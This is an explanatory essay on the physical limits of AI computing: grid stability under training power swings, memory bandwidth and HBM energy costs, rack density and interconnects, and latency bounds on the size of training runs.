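Repeated swings in power are risky if they match a frequency at which the grid tends to oscillate. Choukse and colleagues measured the power drawn by H100 racks during a large training job and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Distant parts of a grid can oscillate against each other at less than 1 cycle per second, and neighbouring power plants at 1 to 2.5. The researchers also warn of damage to turbine shafts, but the critical frequencies they give for shafts start at 7 cycles per second, so most of the measured variation was too slow to match them.

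In 2019, a malfunctioning power plant in Florida drove power oscillations of about 200 megawatts until it was disconnected. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues note that the power draw of a large training job could swing by much more.

Starting or stopping a job can also change power demand faster than power plants can keep up. NVIDIA says plants can take from 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Some grid operators therefore limit how fast a large customer's demand may change. Song and colleagues report limits of 10 megawatts per minute in Alberta and 60 in Denmark. Under Alberta's limit, a 100-megawatt job would need at least ten minutes to reach full power.

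Choukse and colleagues examined three ways to smooth the load. The first, a program called Firefly, runs extra matrix multiplications on a chip whenever the chip's activity drops. It could keep power as high as the chip's full rating and slowed training by less than 5 percent. But checking each chip every millisecond used many processor cores, and a crash in the extra work could crash the training job.

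The second method is built into NVIDIA's GB200. The operator sets a minimum power level and limits on how fast power may rise or fall, and the chip burns extra power when its work needs less than the minimum. In a simulation based on the measured training job, setting the minimum at 90 percent of rated power increased energy use by 10.5 percent. This raises the electricity bill but not the peak power the site needs.

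The minimum power can be set no higher than 90 percent of the rating, and brief peaks can reach at least 110 percent, so power can still vary by 20 percent of the rating. That would exceed the limit if a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

The GB200's smoothing feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for an accelerator, but said only real use would show whether it was. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the life of the built-in smoothing on some newer NVIDIA racks at only one to two years. Oracle adopted a software method instead.

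The third method stores energy in each rack, charging during the quiet phases and discharging during the busy ones. It wastes little energy and can lower the peak. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts for 1.5 seconds, then 40 kilowatts for half a second. Keeping its supply at the 100-kilowatt average takes about 8 watt-hours of storage. If the job stops suddenly and the supply has to fall steadily from that average to zero over ten minutes, the storage must absorb about 8 kilowatt-hours, 1,000 times as much.

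Choukse and colleagues therefore proposed using storage for the regular swings in power and the chips' own controls for starts, stops and moments when storage runs out. They tested the storage part only in simulation. NVIDIA has since combined the two approaches. Its *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack product that limits power, stores energy and burns extra power when needed.

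Grid supply is a separate limit that smoothing cannot remove. A data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, but according to Song and colleagues, the grid work takes 5 to 10 years.

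## Memory bandwidth and the power it costs

Even with enough power and cooling, an accelerator can be limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth, so a processor can end up waiting for data. This limit is called the memory wall.

### A forecast that came true late

Wulf and McKee (1994), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, made the case with a short calculation. A processor keeps some data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and fetches the rest from DRAM, the slower chips of main memory. If it finds a fraction *p* of its data in the cache, an average access takes

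$$t_{\text{avg}} = p\,t_c + (1-p)\,t_m$$

where *t*꜀ and *t*ₘ are the access times of the cache and the DRAM. At least one instruction in five uses memory, so once an average access takes more than five clock cycles, a faster processor no longer speeds up the program. Wulf and McKee assumed that the cache would hold 99 percent of the data, that processors would improve by 80 percent a year and that DRAM would improve by 7 percent. The average access would then take 1.5 cycles in 2000, 8 in 2005 and 99 in 2010.

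They added that their prediction was "probably wrong too", like earlier forecasts of the end of progress. HPCwire's *Up Against the Memory Wall* (2008) credits bigger and better-designed caches with postponing the wall, and TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* calls the assumption of a fixed cache miss rate the argument's main flaw. Clock speeds also stopped rising in 2004, so processors did not keep improving by 80 percent a year.

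Large neural networks brought the problem back because their weights do not fit in any cache. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that over 20 years the peak speed of server chips grew 3.0-fold every two years, while DRAM bandwidth grew only 1.6-fold.

Memory bandwidth has grown faster recently. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, and NVIDIA lists Rubin at 19.2, a 2.4-fold increase every two years. Over the same period, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.0-fold every two years and 8-bit speed grew 3.0-fold. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has therefore narrowed for 16-bit arithmetic and widened for 8-bit.

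### The roofline model

Whether memory or arithmetic limits a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte fetched from memory. In the roofline model,

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(\text{peak speed},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{arithmetic intensity})$$

On a graph of speed against intensity, the line slopes upward until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat. It flattens at the break-even intensity, which is peak speed divided by bandwidth. For the H100 at 16 bits, this is 990 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 300 operations per byte. A program with an intensity of 100 can reach only about a third of the chip's peak.

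| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Break-even at 16 bits (operations per byte) | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 3.35 | 300 | 590 | not supported |
| Blackwell (2024) | 8 | 310 | 630 | 1,250 |
| Rubin (2026) | 19.2 | 210 | 910 | 1,820 |

The rise from left to right is less severe than it looks, because smaller numbers also take up fewer bytes. Using a weight once takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which works out to one operation per byte for a 16-bit weight, two for an 8-bit weight and four for a 4-bit weight. To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H100 must use each weight it fetches about 300 times at 16 or 8 bits, while Rubin must do so about 210 times at 16 bits and about 460 times at 8 or 4 bits.

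### Generating text for one user, then for many

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read all the active weights from memory. (In a mixture-of-experts model, each token activates only some blocks of weights, called experts.)

A model with 70 billion weights, all active and stored at 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights for each token, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens per second. The 140 billion operations for each token would take only 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. A chip with ten times the arithmetic and the same memory would therefore be no faster, whereas Rubin's higher bandwidth would allow 274 tokens per second.

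Operators get many more tokens per second from a chip by batching, which means generating the next token for many users at once. The chip then reads each weight once per batch instead of once per user. If weights were the only data it had to read, Rubin could serve up to about 460 users at once while barely slowing down.

But each user also has a key-value cache. The model compares every new token with all the earlier ones, and it stores numbers (keys and values) for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The chip has to read a user's whole cache for each of that user's new tokens, and users can share cached data only where their texts begin identically.

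Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 163,840 numbers per token, so at 8 bits each, a 10,000-token conversation takes up 1.6 gigabytes. The table shows the upper limits for such conversations on one Rubin.

| Users | Data read per step (GB) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Share of 8-bit arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 268 | 268 | 0.3% |
| 16 | 96 | 200 | 3,200 | 3% |
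| 64 | 175 | 110 | 7,000 | 7% |
| 128 | 280 | 69 | 8,800 | 8% |

Serving 16 users instead of one raises total output 12-fold, and each user still gets three quarters of the original speed. Going from 64 to 128 users adds only 25 percent to the total and slows each user by 38 percent. At 128 users, the weights and caches nearly fill Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory, while more than nine tenths of its arithmetic capacity is still idle. Even with unlimited memory capacity, total output could not exceed 11,700 tokens per second, because each token would still require reading 1.6 gigabytes of cache.

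Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less than dense models. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 128 tokens uses each expert only four times on average, but the chip still has to read the weights of nearly all the experts.

Real systems do not reach these limits. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran Llama 70B on four H100s with 32 requests at a time. While generating text, the chips used 32 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, partly because it took time to start each small piece of work and exchange results between chips. They drew 34 percent of their rated power, compared with 90 percent while processing prompts.

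Processing a prompt takes less memory bandwidth per token than generating text because the whole prompt is available at the start, so the processor can read each weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel server processor with two small models of similar size. BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, was much faster than GPT-2, which generated one token at a time, although both performed about the same number of operations.

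Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) write in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that arithmetic usually limits training, because training works on many tokens at once. They add that reinforcement learning, now an important part of training, involves generating large amounts of text. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more as reinforcement learning's share of training grows.

### What it costs to move a bit

Estimates of the energy HBM uses per bit differ by more than a factor of two. Adiletta and colleagues add up the energy of each step inside an HBM3E stack and check the result against a published figure of 3.4 picojoules per bit. *LLMET* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 5.7. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured real chips. The memory of NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, drew 248 watts,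 or 35 percent of the chip's power rating, while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second. That is 6.9 picojoules per bit.

Rubin uses HBM4 memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 40 watts per HBM4 stack, which works out to 3.1 picojoules per bit. Wccftech's *Next-Gen HBM Architecture Detailed* gives 75 watts, which implies 4.7 picojoules per bit. The model that Olgun and colleagues built from their measurements gives 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit.

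Links that leave the package can use more energy. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives 5 picojoules per bit for copper cables, which reach about one metre at the highest speeds. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives 12 to 21 picojoules per bit for existing optical links.

| Path | Energy (picojoules per bit) |
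|---|---|
| On-chip cache of 40 to 128 megabytes | 0.5–0.9 |
| HBM3E | 3.4–6.9 |
| HBM4 | 3.1–6.7 |
| Copper cable between packages | 5 |
| Optical link between packages | 12–21 |

The measured figure is probably the best guide to a chip's total power, because it includes everything the memory draws while it works, such as the energy to refresh its stored charge. The figure comes from a test designed to read as fast as possible, so ordinary programs may use less.

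Memory power equals the number of bits transferred per second times the energy per bit. At 4 picojoules per bit, the H100's memory uses 107 watts at 3.35 terabytes per second, and Rubin's uses 614 watts at 19.2 terabytes per second. At 6.7 picojoules per bit, Rubin's memory uses about 1,030 watts, which is 57 percent of a total of 1,800 watts or 45 percent of the unofficial figure of 2,300 watts. When a program needs both memory and arithmetic at full speed, the power used by memory is unavailable for arithmetic.

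Energy per bit is hardly falling. Olgun and colleagues calculate that HBM4 at its standard top speed uses between 0 and 6 percent less energy per bit than HBM3E, depending on its supply voltages. If bandwidth kept growing 2.4-fold every two years and each bit took 6.7 picojoules, Rubin's successor in 2028 would need about 2,500 watts for its memory alone.

Most of this energy goes into wires inside the memory. Adiletta and colleagues cite a finding that 74 percent of an HBM stack's energy goes into moving data within it, and only 14 percent into the connection to the processor. Moving a bit uses about 0.2 picojoules for each millimetre of wire and about 0.15 for each layer of the stack. Energy use also depends on the data, because a wire uses switching energy only when its value changes. Olgun and colleagues chose data that flipped as many wires as possible, and older HBM2 chips drew 24 percent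 more power on average than they did under the most demanding standard test. Designers who rely on that test could provide too little power or cooling.

Batching saves energy as well as time. In the Rubin example, at 6.7 picojoules per bit, the memory uses 3.8 joules per token when serving one user and 0.12 when serving 128.

### What limits bandwidth

An accelerator's memory bandwidth is the number of HBM stacks times the data connections per stack times the speed of each connection. Ma and Patterson list the maximum for each generation.

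| Generation | Year | Connections per stack | Speed of each (gigabits per second) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 |

From the H100 to Rubin, NVIDIA increased the number of memory stacks from five to eight, doubled the connections per stack and ran each connection about 1.8 times as fast. Together, these changes increased bandwidth 5.7-fold.

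The length of the processor's edge limits the number of memory stacks. An HBM3E stack has to sit right beside the processor because more than 1,000 wires connect the two. Patel and colleagues explain that memory can use only two of the four edges, because links to other chips take the other two. Doubling the length and width of a processor gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for memory.

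Splitting the processor into smaller dies creates more edge for memory connections. Adiletta and colleagues designed an accelerator with nearly ten times the H100's memory edge for the same area of processor silicon. They also propose HBM stacks with much less capacity, which have shorter internal wires and use an estimated 1.45 picojoules per bit. In their simulations, the system generated text with up to 45 times less delay than a group of H100s with the same power rating. Nobody has built the system, and the small stacks would cost about 1.8 times as much per gigabyte.

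Faster connections are harder to manufacture reliably. All About Circuits gives the HBM4 standard's speed as 8 gigabits per second, and Rubin runs at about 9.4. Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* says NVIDIA raised its bandwidth target for Rubin from 13 terabytes per second in March 2025 to 22 in January 2026, then lowered it to about 20 because of supplier difficulties.

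Taller stacks mainly add capacity. According to Adiletta and colleagues, four layers are enough to use the full width of the connection, and further layers share it. The height of a stack is limited because it has to be level with the processor beside it. The industry has raised the maximum from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. Taller stacks also fail more often in manufacturing. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly, 92 percent of 8-layer stacks work but only 85 percent of 16-layer ones.

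### Paying for wider HBM

The next version, HBM4E, should reach 3 terabytes per second per stack, 2.5 times as much as HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* reports that the matching circuits on the processor will use 9 watts per stack instead of 6. These circuits will therefore move much more data per watt, but they are the part of the system that uses the least energy.

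Wccftech describes a roadmap that reaches 64 terabytes per second per stack with HBM8. At the 4.7 picojoules per bit implied by its HBM4 figures, one such stack would draw 2,400 watts. The roadmap therefore depends on cutting energy per bit by roughly a factor of ten, which recent generations have not come close to doing.

Price is a more immediate obstacle. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became 35 percent more expensive per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper until the shortage of 2026. *Sangam* (2025) estimates that an H100's processor die costs $486 to make and a 16-gigabyte HBM stack $1,760. The second figure looks too high for one stack, but even if it covers all six in the module, the memory costs 3.6 times as much as the die.

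TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that shortages and uncertain HBM4E schedules have led NVIDIA to consider shorter memory stacks or ordinary HBM4 for Rubin Ultra, its next accelerator.

### Keeping the weights on the chip

Groq, a company whose technology NVIDIA now sells, builds processors that hold a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory used for processor caches. NVIDIA rates each Groq 3 chip's memory bandwidth at 150 terabytes per second, nearly eight times Rubin's. Each chip holds only 500 megabytes, however. A rack of 256 Groq 3 chips has 27 times the bandwidth of a rack of 72 Rubins and less than a hundredth of the memory. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights would fill almost four of these Groq racks before storing any user's key-value cache.

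NVIDIA reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second on Groq's system running Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, with a context of 100,000 tokens. One Rubin reading 31 gigabytes of weights for every token could not exceed 620 tokens per second. This comparison somewhat overstates Groq's advantage, because several Rubins could share the work and because Groq's system can use a small model to draft tokens for the large one to check.

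Ma and Patterson consider on-chip memory insufficient by itself, and note that Groq and Cerebras, which builds wafer-sized chips, both later had to add external DRAM. On-chip memory also uses considerable power at high bandwidth. At 0.5 picojoules per bit, reading 150 terabytes per second would take 600 watts per chip. That energy per bit is for large caches, and small memories right beside the arithmetic units probably use less.

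Denser on-chip memory might reduce the energy needed to process prompts. Lee and colleagues simulated two A100s with the 40-megabyte cache replaced by a 1-gigabyte cache built in layers above the transistors. Processing a 16,000-token prompt with Llama 70B took 44 percent less energy. On a B200-like system with a 4-gigabyte cache, the saving was at most 24 percent. Such caches are still far too small to hold a large model's weights.

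### Different chips for prompts and answers

Prompt processing needs little bandwidth, so NVIDIA planned a cheaper chip for it, Rubin CPX. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes a chip with 128 gigabytes of graphics-card memory, which costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM and provides 2 terabytes per second, a tenth of Rubin's bandwidth. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, NVIDIA appears to have replaced this plan in 2026 with the Groq rack, which specialises in generating text instead.

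Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes one arrangement, in which Rubins process the prompt and pass the key-value cache to the Groq chips once per turn. In another, Rubins keep the caches and compute attention, while Groq chips do the rest of the work for each token. This puts the large caches in HBM and the weights in SRAM, but data has to travel between the two kinds of chip in every layer of the model.

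NVIDIA, the seller, projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models with trillions of weights. The projection applies to very fast responses with long contexts, where HBM performs worst. Operators also have to guess how many of each kind of chip they will need, because a Groq rack is of little use for training.

### Smaller caches and cheaper storage

Storing keys and values at 4 bits instead of 8 halves the size of the cache. In the Rubin example, this would raise the output for 128 users by 60 percent, from 8,800 to 14,000 tokens per second, and the freed memory would hold the caches of about 128 more users. Storing them at 4 bits also loses some precision, so developers have to test the effect on each model.

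Much of this compression has already happened. Llama 3 70B shares each set of keys and values among eight query heads, which makes the cache an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Patel and colleagues observe that developers tend to use any memory they gain for larger models and longer contexts. Doubling the conversation to 20,000 tokens would cancel the gain from 4-bit storage.

Operators can also free space in HBM by moving inactive caches to ordinary DRAM or flash storage, but active users' caches must stay in HBM. Ma and Patterson describe flash stacks that would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM stacks, and read at a similar speed for up to twice the power. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits weights better than caches, which change with every token. Son, Park and colleagues found in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026)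 that stacked flash could allow larger batches on fewer chips, but only if its endurance improved greatly.

### Computing inside or under the memory

Doing the arithmetic close to the data avoids sending the data over most of the wires. Samsung and SK Hynix have built memory chips with small processors beside the memory cells, and Ma and Patterson credit this approach with 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But programmers have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact, and processing circuits made in a DRAM process are slow and take space from the memory.

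Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processor on a separate die very close to the memory, where each piece of the model can be as large as 16 to 32 gigabytes. Placing the processor in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would leave the bandwidth unchanged but cut power by a factor of two to three.

Bonding DRAM directly onto a processor reduces the power further. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) cites 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules per bit, at which Rubin's bandwidth would take 101 to 135 watts. However, DRAM tolerates less heat than a processor does. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, because generating text needs so little arithmetic. In the example with 128 users, a tenth of Rubin's 8-bit speed would be enough. Such a chip would process prompts and train models about ten times more slowly than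 Rubin, so operators would still need ordinary accelerators for both.

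## Racks and clusters: whether spreading out escapes the limits

If chips are hard to cool and power when close together, an operator can place them further apart. Five 40-kilowatt racks are easier to cool than one 200-kilowatt rack and hold the same number of chips. Floor space costs little compared with accelerators, so AI companies would have no reason to pack racks tightly if distant chips worked together as well as close ones.

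### What density buys

Large models need more memory and computing power than one chip has, so several chips share the work of each layer and combine their results before starting the next. Copper cables can carry this traffic with little energy, but at the highest speeds they reach only about a metre. Scale-up joins chips tightly enough to act almost as one, usually within a rack, while scale-out joins many racks over a slower network.

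An H100 exchanges data much faster with chips in its own server than with chips elsewhere. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) puts the chip's bandwidth at 900 gigabytes per second within the server, counting both directions, and about 100 gigabytes per second outside it.

Communication delays also limit the gain from adding chips. Eight H100s that share the 8-bit weights of Llama 3 70B can read them in 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 21 for one H100. But the model has 80 layers, and the chips have to combine results twice in each. At about 10 microseconds per exchange, typical for eight chips in one server, this brings the total to 4.2 milliseconds per token, which limits a single user to about 240 tokens per second. If each exchange took 50 microseconds, the limit would be about 95, however fast the chips could calculate.

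Rack power has risen about fivefold since the H100. NVIDIA rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, so a rack of four servers draws about 40 kilowatts. A Blackwell rack, with 72 accelerators joined by copper, draws about 120 kilowatts, and a Rubin rack with the same number draws 180 to 220. Slightly more than half of the increase came from fitting 72 accelerators in a rack instead of 32, and the rest came from higher power per accelerator.

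### The Kyber rack

Kyber was meant to continue this trend. NVIDIA showed it in 2025 as a 600-kilowatt rack with 72 upright compute blades. The version it showed in March 2026 had 36 blades and about half the chip density. NVIDIA did not give a power figure for that version, which may draw closer to 300 kilowatts.

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber rack had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, because its midplane was too hard to manufacture. The midplane is a circuit board that connects the compute blades at the front to the switches at the back, and it carries every link between the rack's 144 accelerators. Tom's Hardware describes a board of almost a square metre with 78 layers, made by bonding three 26-layer boards together. Its copper traces are at most 25 micrometres apart, and their impedance has to stay within 5 percent of its target to keep the signals readable.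 Replacing the midplane with cables would take more than 20,000 of them.

NVIDIA had also planned to bolt two current racks back to back. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, it dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the "odd design and heavy operational burden". The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* reports that NVIDIA also cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra, leaving a two-die version with about half the performance.

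NVIDIA responded that its roadmap was "intact" but did not say whether it meant the original or a revised one. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later promised "giant amounts" of the current Rubin systems without addressing the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). Suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on NVIDIA's chip roadmap, according to Tu (2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*).

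If SemiAnalysis is right, wiring limited rack density before cooling or power did, because NVIDIA could demonstrate the board but not yet manufacture it reliably in quantity. Heat and power may still have contributed, since the reason for the lower density in March is unclear and the 800-volt supply that Kyber needs also seems to be late.

The delay would keep NVIDIA's largest copper-linked group at 72 accelerators from 2024 until 2028. SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to make up the difference by selling more of its existing racks, so customers could still add computing power.

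### Light instead of copper

Optical links can join chips in different racks. A transmitter turns the electrical signal into pulses of light, a glass fibre carries them, and a receiver turns them back into an electrical signal. The light hardly weakens over distances within a building, but the conversion takes energy. Each Rubin can send 1.8 terabytes per second to other accelerators in its rack. At that rate, copper links use 72 watts, at 5 picojoules per bit. Existing optical links, at 12 to 21 picojoules per bit, would use 170 to 300 watts. The difference is 6 to 13 percent of the chip's 1,800 watts, which is significant but not prohibitive.

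Light in fibre takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre, so a 50-metre link adds a quarter of a microsecond each way. That is small compared with the 10 microseconds that an exchange among eight chips takes, although the extra switches in a larger network also add delay.

Google's TPU v4 systems show that optical scale-up works. They join 4,096 chips, with copper links inside each rack and optical links between racks. NVIDIA plans to use co-packaged optics, which put the converter between electrical and optical signals in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels a much shorter distance and needs less energy. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced two multi-rack systems that use this technology, NVL576 and NVL1152 (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia*). By July, SemiAnalysis expected the NVL576, which joins eight racks, to arrive late or in small numbers. It did not expect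 NVIDIA's optical switches to be ready for full production before Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

### Training across several sites

Spreading a training job over several sites, sometimes called scale-across, avoids the need to find enough electricity in one place. It relies on data parallelism, in which each site has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. The sites then average their gradients, which determine how each weight changes, so they have to communicate once per training step instead of several times per layer.

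Suppose a dozen sites train a model with a trillion weights and exchange 16-bit gradients once per second. Each site receives almost 4 terabytes per step, or about 30 trillion bits per second, enough to fill about 75 links of 400 gigabits per second each. Even at 1,000 picojoules per bit, far more than a link inside a building uses, moving this data takes only 30 kilowatts per site. Between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, each message takes at least 5 milliseconds, a small part of a one-second step.

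Training can also work over much slower connections. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that trains models on computers joined by ordinary internet links and averages weights in the background so that the computers can keep working. *Agora* concludes from a theoretical analysis that the communication limits relax as models grow. One likely reason is that doubling a layer's width quadruples the arithmetic per token but only doubles the data that passes to the next layer.

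Some companies already train models across sites. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 in several data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network joining its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. In 2025, Epoch AI outlined a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It also reported that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites grew by about 43 percent a year.

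Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle as the largest in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more computing capacity than New Carlisle despite its lower power capacity of about 946 megawatts. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2029.

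Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers a longer period, from 2019 to 2025. The performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, their power needs doubled every year, and their efficiency at 16 bits improved 1.34-fold. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold. Power per chip, including its share of the rest of the site, therefore rose about 25 percent a year. More power contributed one doubling of performance a year, and better efficiency only 0.4 of a doubling. (Multiplying the two gives 2.7 instead of 2.5, a gap within the uncertainty of the power estimate.)

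Spreading out has worked well so far for increasing total computing, but it helps less when all the chips have to work on a single job.

### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Each training step processes a batch of tokens, calculates the gradients and adjusts the model's weights. The next step needs the adjusted weights, so it cannot start until the current one finishes. Within a step, each layer also has to wait for the one before it.

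A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the model can learn more per step and needs fewer steps. But the benefit levels off once the gradient is accurate enough. In an approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, the progress per step is

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + b_{\text{crit}}/b}$$

where *b* is the batch size and *b*꜀ᵣᵢₜ the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size achieves half of the maximum progress. Doubling it takes twice the arithmetic but achieves only a third more per step.

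With the batch size capped, the only way to speed up training is to divide each step among more chips. With enough chips, moving data eventually takes longer than the arithmetic. A matrix multiplication is like a cube, with arithmetic proportional to its volume and data movement to its surface area. Cutting it into eight smaller cubes leaves each chip with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data movement. Once data movement limits the speed, using eight times as many chips makes each step only about four times as fast.

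Beyond that, delay sets a strict minimum. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each of *L* blocks of layers needs two matrix multiplications in a row, and the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, needs two more. If each takes at least *t*ₗ, training on *D* tokens takes at least

$$t_{\min} = \frac{D}{b} \times 4L\,t_L$$

They assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and a delay of 9 microseconds, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month training run can therefore fit about 2.2 billion steps, or 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per weight, the largest model would have about 4 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the limit is roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations.

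Data movement significantly slows training much earlier. In the full simulation of H100 clusters, chips fall below 80 percent of the speed each can sustain alone when training runs exceed about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. For mixture-of-experts models, the threshold is 7 × 10²⁸. The table shows how the threshold changes for ordinary models, in which every weight is active.

| Assumption | Largest efficient run (operations) |
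|---|---|
| H100 servers on a standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Scale-up bandwidth between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Standard hardware, faster growth in batch size | 3 × 10³³ |

The third row shows how density, or optical links with the same bandwidth, could help training. Either raises the threshold 20-fold, or 2,500-fold when combined with shorter delays.

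The largest current site has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, a quarter of the lowest threshold of 2 × 10²⁸. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, a three-month run will reach that threshold in early 2028 and the limit of 2 × 10³¹ in late 2033. Money could run out before then, since a run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

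### How large a batch can be

The last row of the table matters most because it depends only on how fast the critical batch size grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate assumes that it grows with total training operations to the power of 1/6. Results from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest a power of 0.33, which raises the threshold by about five orders of magnitude. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered this rather optimistic, because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data than is optimal for their size. Their estimates are also sensitive to error, since the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size. They warn that their simple formulas could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

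*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that later work ties the critical batch size mostly to the number of training tokens rather than to model size. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a fit in which the critical batch size grows as the number of tokens to the power of 0.47. If the number of tokens grows as the square root of total operations, as it usually does, the critical batch size grows as total operations to the power of 0.24, about halfway between the two earlier assumptions. Using this exponent in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, which also accounts for models getting deeper as they grow, raises the absolute limit from about 2 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³³ operations. But the fit comes from a model with only 302 million weights, so it is weak evidence about models a million times larger.

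Developers can also enlarge batches as training proceeds. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured the critical batch size during the training of two models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion. It was near zero at first, rose quickly and then levelled off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them later trained the smaller model slightly better in 43 percent fewer steps. If that saving held for the largest runs, the limit set by delay would rise about threefold.

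Better training algorithms have helped less. Muon, a newer method for turning gradients into weight changes, needs 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than the standard method. *Muon* (2025) reports that this advantage lasts or grows at large batch sizes, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also found Muon ahead of the standard method throughout training.

Dividing up a training step already hits limits in much smaller runs. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) simulated training a 70-billion-weight model on H100s with a fixed batch size. Eight times as many chips made each step only 3.75 times faster, and dividing the model further brought no gain.

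The builders of Apertus, a Swiss language model, ran into a similar problem on real hardware. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the fixed delay of each exchange added up and slowed training even when the network had enough bandwidth. The team merged many small exchanges into fewer large ones. After this and other changes, training a 70-billion-weight model on 4,096 chips was about 80 percent as efficient as ideal scaling.

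### The delay that remains

The serial part of the job resembles the clock-speed stall because adding chips doesn't speed it up. By Amdahl's law, a step that takes at least 3.6 milliseconds on a million chips takes just as long on two million.

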